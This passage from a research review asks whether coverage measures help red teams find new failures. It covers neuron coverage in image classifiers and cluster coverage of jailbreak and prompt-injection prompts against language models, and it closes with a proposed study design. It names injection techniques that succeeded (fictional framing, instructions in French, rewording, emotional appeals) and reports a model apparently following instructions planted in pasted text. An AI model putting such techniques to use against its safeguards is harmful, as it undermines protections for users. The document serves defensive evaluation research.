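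The check matters more as evidence about clusters. Subsets that reached more clusters didn't reveal more faults, even though the same features defined both the clusters and the faults. This result counts against representational coverage, which the shared features should have favoured.

However, random subsets of equal size tend to cover similar numbers of clusters, which makes it hard to detect a relationship between coverage and new failures. Coverage can vary much more among the test sets that red teams compare, because people build them in different ways. A stronger test would compare subsets deliberately built to have high or low coverage.

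### Choosing tests that raise coverage

The correlations don't show whether a search that aims for coverage would do better. In 2020, Yan and colleagues found that networks didn't improve as the coverage of their training data increased. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated part of that work and extended it to a larger network and higher-resolution images.

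Both studies used DeepHunter, a program that alters images, for example by rotating or blurring them. The researchers selected altered images that the network misclassified and that raised coverage. They added these images to the training data in stages and retrained the network. None of the measures of network quality improved steadily as coverage rose.

As a control, Yang and colleagues retrained networks on misclassified images that didn't raise coverage. Images that raised coverage were no better as training data, with no significant difference on any of 11 measures. This suggests that the benefit of retraining on a failed test didn't depend on whether the test activated new neurons.

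Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with gradient-based attacks, which use the network's parameters to calculate small changes to an image that are meant to cause errors. The gradient-based attacks caused more errors, but training networks on the images they produced lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images. The same was true when DeepHunter could only make changes such as adding noise or adjusting brightness. They conclude that the two methods uncover different defects.

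This is the most encouraging result for coverage in the older research, because DeepHunter found fewer failures than a stronger attack but still found some that the attack missed. But the experiment didn't include a version of DeepHunter that altered images at random and ignored coverage, so those failures may be due entirely to the way DeepHunter alters images.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term for neuron coverage to a gradient-based attack. According to Yang and colleagues, this made the attack worse at causing errors. Trying to increase coverage can therefore make it harder to find failures.

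Other studies relate coverage to a network's overall quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an input must change before the prediction changes. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also describes work that found only weak correlations between coverage and fairness. Robustness and fairness measure discovery less directly than the fault counts do, because a network can be fragile or unfair whether or not a test reveals how.

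### What carries over to language models

A coverage score can respond to known attacks without helping researchers find new ones. Many researchers have validated coverage criteria by showing that adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors, raise the score. Aghababaeyan and colleagues object that this doesn't show that a criterion can find faults with natural images, and they cite studies that found a relationship between coverage and faults only for adversarial images. Wei and colleagues used a similar test for RACC, requiring successful jailbreaks to raise its score.

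Code coverage also relies on the assumption that inputs that run the same code will pass or fail together, so that one input can represent the others. An image classifier can give two almost identical images different labels, and a language model can refuse one prompt but answer a close variant, so the assumption fails for both. The result for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the rest of its cluster.

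Other parts of this evidence may not apply to clustering attack prompts. Neuron coverage treats each neuron separately, but language models store many concepts as patterns across neurons. Clustering whole vectors avoids this problem, so the failure of neuron coverage is weak evidence about clustering. The cluster counts for image subsets are more relevant, but they come from only two small networks.

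Failures were also common in the image experiments. The networks misclassified between 12% and 17% of test images, so a random subset of 100 contained a dozen or more errors. A well-defended language model may fail on only one prompt in thousands. Coverage could be more useful for such a model than it was for images if the failures lie in a few regions that random prompts seldom reach, or less useful if they are scattered through regions that otherwise look safe. The image results don't show which is true.

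An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so every fault is a confusion between labels, whereas a language model can fail in ways nobody has listed. This makes novel failures more important but also much harder to count.

### Predicting successes is easier than predicting discoveries

The evidence from language models is strongest for the claim about successful attacks, since RACC selected them from a pool more often than chance would. But a team can predict success rates without learning anything about new kinds of failure.

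*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* tried to identify the most easily jailbroken quarter of a group of models from their responses to 50 prompts instead of the full set of 2,622. It embedded each model's responses, compared them with those of models whose attack success rates were already known, and combined the result with the share of the 50 attacks that worked. The combined method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25.

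Harmless prompts were about as informative as a typical category of harmful ones, so the embeddings seem to capture how cautious a model is in general. This helps in deciding which models to prioritize, but it can't show which untried attack would work.

There is less evidence about whether coverage predicts how many kinds of failure are found. *ASPIRE* found more distinct vulnerabilities when it explored than when it only exploited attacks that had already worked. However, it explored using a graph of the target's tools, not clusters.

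AutoPI provides some evidence that a systematic search can find what other attackers miss. In scenarios that the benchmark's fixed injection didn't break, Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI succeeded once with a fictional frame and once with an instruction written in French. No rival attacker succeeded with either technique. But splitting up the instruction, rewording it and appealing to emotion each worked for at least one rival and never for AutoPI's full search. All five techniques were already in PIAtlas, so none of these successes revealed a new technique.

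Good-Turing estimates come closer to predicting new failures because they concern future successful attacks. But they estimate what the same search would find next, and a developer also needs to know what a different team would find.

### Training on varied attacks

Other researchers have studied whether varied attacks make better training data. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that defenders learn from too few strategies. It reports the result, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, that training a defender on attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unseen attack family by five percentage points.

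The increase is modest, but its direction is surprising because one might expect extra attack data to help at least a little, even against a different kind of attack. The extra data may have taught the defender to rely on features of the two templates.

He, Wang and colleagues therefore built RETA, which rewards an attacker model for strategies that differ from those in its earlier attacks. The defender trains on the resulting attacks and also learns to check whether each action serves the user's task. Across six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 2.92% on one target model and 3.75% on the other. The variety of the training attacks and the checking step may each have contributed to these low rates, but the overall result doesn't separate their effects.

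A better comparison would change only the variety of the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), in which Dabas and colleagues varied how many attack skills the training data covered. Wider coverage made models more resistant to unseen jailbreaks even when the training set stayed the same size, so the improvement was not due to more data.

Damianakis and Psounis also describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results apparently made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted.

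All these results concern training. The researchers varied a defender's training data and measured how well it resisted an attack that they already knew about but had held out of that data. A study of discovery would leave the model unchanged, vary the prompts, and count previously unknown failures.

The training results support an indirect argument for coverage. If resistance to one kind of attack doesn't carry over to another, testing only one can't show that a model is safe from the other. This is a reason to test many kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that clusters identify the right ones. Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet trained a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so it is also unknown whether AutoPI's broader coverage improves protection.

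Known prompts could also help predict later failures if attackers reuse old strategies. He, Wang and colleagues cite an analysis which found that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine strategies from earlier ones. If so, a good reference set may already contain the strategies used in many future attacks. But ordinary cluster coverage does not increase when a prompt combines familiar strategies in a new way, as the example of the red nose shows. A team that wanted to anticipate recombined attacks would need to count pairs of strategies as well as single clusters.

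### When one kind of data can stand in for another

A study of activation probes shows that the value of variety depends on what a model has to learn. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states to detect something, such as a harmful reply. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction.

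Four language models wrote the training conversations, which were of several kinds corresponding to the evaluation datasets. Checkervarty compared probes trained on the kind being tested, on a mixture, and on every kind except the one being tested. The figures below are medians for generated conversations from the experiments on Gemma-3-27B-IT.

| | High stakes | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
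|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Examples of the tested kind needed for half the improvement | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixed examples needed to match one of the tested kind | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Share of the improvement without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | about two thirds |
| Accuracy on other kinds after training on one | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The last row shows the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The figures for real conversations were lower (0.87, 0.75 and 0.59) but in the same order.

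A probe needs only a few examples of any one kind. When it is trained to detect high stakes, those examples also provide most of what it needs to detect the other kinds, so variety adds little. Failures to follow instructions, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a source that the user supplied, are less alike, so training on one kind gives only limited help with another.

This study also concerns training. Checkervarty defined the kinds in advance and measured how much data a classifier needed to recognise them, so the experiment could not have revealed a new kind.

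Red teams could still borrow the method by training a classifier on every cluster except one to predict which attacks succeed, then evaluating it on the cluster they left out. Accurate predictions would suggest that testing this cluster adds little information about success rates, while poor ones would be a reason to test it directly. The team would still have to read the successful attacks, because a cluster with a predictable success rate could contain an unfamiliar failure.

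### Designing a decisive study

A decisive study would start with one fixed version of a target model and a cut-off date. Using only material from before that date, researchers would choose the reference set, representation and clusters, and list the kinds of failure already known. They would publish these choices before looking at any later material. The encoder should also predate the cut-off, or it could have been trained on descriptions of later attacks.

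The researchers would then collect later prompts from other sources, such as a public competition or user reports. They would run all the prompts on the same version of the model, so that an update couldn't create or remove a failure. The collected prompts should include unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones, because otherwise any way of choosing prompts would appear to find failures.

Each selection method would choose the same number of prompts without seeing the results:

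| Method | How it chooses prompts |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Draws from the pool with equal probability |
| Clusters | Reaches as many of the frozen clusters as possible |
| Taxonomy counts | Includes as many techniques and harm categories as possible |
| Embedding diversity | Maximises a diversity metric such as the Vendi score, ignoring the reference set |

The researchers should run the cluster method once with sentence embeddings and once with the target's hidden states, to see whether access to the target's internals improves the choice of prompts. The experiments on RACC don't include this comparison.

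Methods that test the same number of prompts can still use different amounts of compute. Assigning techniques may require several calls to a language model, and computing hidden states requires running the target on the whole pool. A second comparison should therefore give every method the same total compute, including preparation, so that methods that use less compute can test more prompts.

People should define the failure kinds without seeing the clusters or knowing which method chose each prompt. If the clusters defined the kinds, reaching more clusters would tend to produce more kinds by construction. The labellers would read the exchanges in which an attack succeeded and group those that seem to share a cause. A second team should repeat the work independently to show how much the count depends on judgement. The researchers could then borrow the repair test from the image study. They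 would retrain a copy of the model on some failures from each group and check whether it improves more on the rest of that group than on failures in other groups.

The study would also need enough novel failures. Suppose the later work contains 40 novel kinds of failure, each triggered by one prompt in 1,000. A random set of 200 prompts has an 18% chance of revealing any given kind, so it would reveal about seven on average. If choosing by cluster doubled the share of prompts that trigger each kind, the average would rise to about 13. Luck could easily change either count by two or three, so the researchers should draw many sets with each method. They should also repeat the study on several target models, since drawing more sets from one pool doesn't add novel failures to it.

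Some novel failures will come from prompts outside every frozen cluster. The researchers should count these separately. If most novel failures come from such outliers, a list of them would be more useful to a red team than a coverage percentage.

Researchers could use the same data to test whether high coverage is a good reason to stop testing. They would take an older test set and divide the frozen clusters into those it reached and those it missed. They would then draw 2,000 later attempts from each group, using equal numbers because later teams may have concentrated on one group. If the attempts in missed clusters revealed 20 new kinds of failure and those in reached clusters revealed five, the older set's coverage would have helped predict where the remaining failures were. If both revealed about ten, coverage would not have helped predict this.

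Clustering would fail as a guide to searching if, in a study large enough to detect a useful difference, prompt sets chosen by cluster revealed no more new kinds of failure than random sets requiring the same resources. This would be true even if the sets chosen by cluster produced more successful attacks or found more of the known kinds of failure. If they revealed more new kinds than random sets but no more than sets chosen by taxonomy counts or embedding diversity, coverage would have some predictive value, but a team would have little reason to prefer clusters to these simpler methods.
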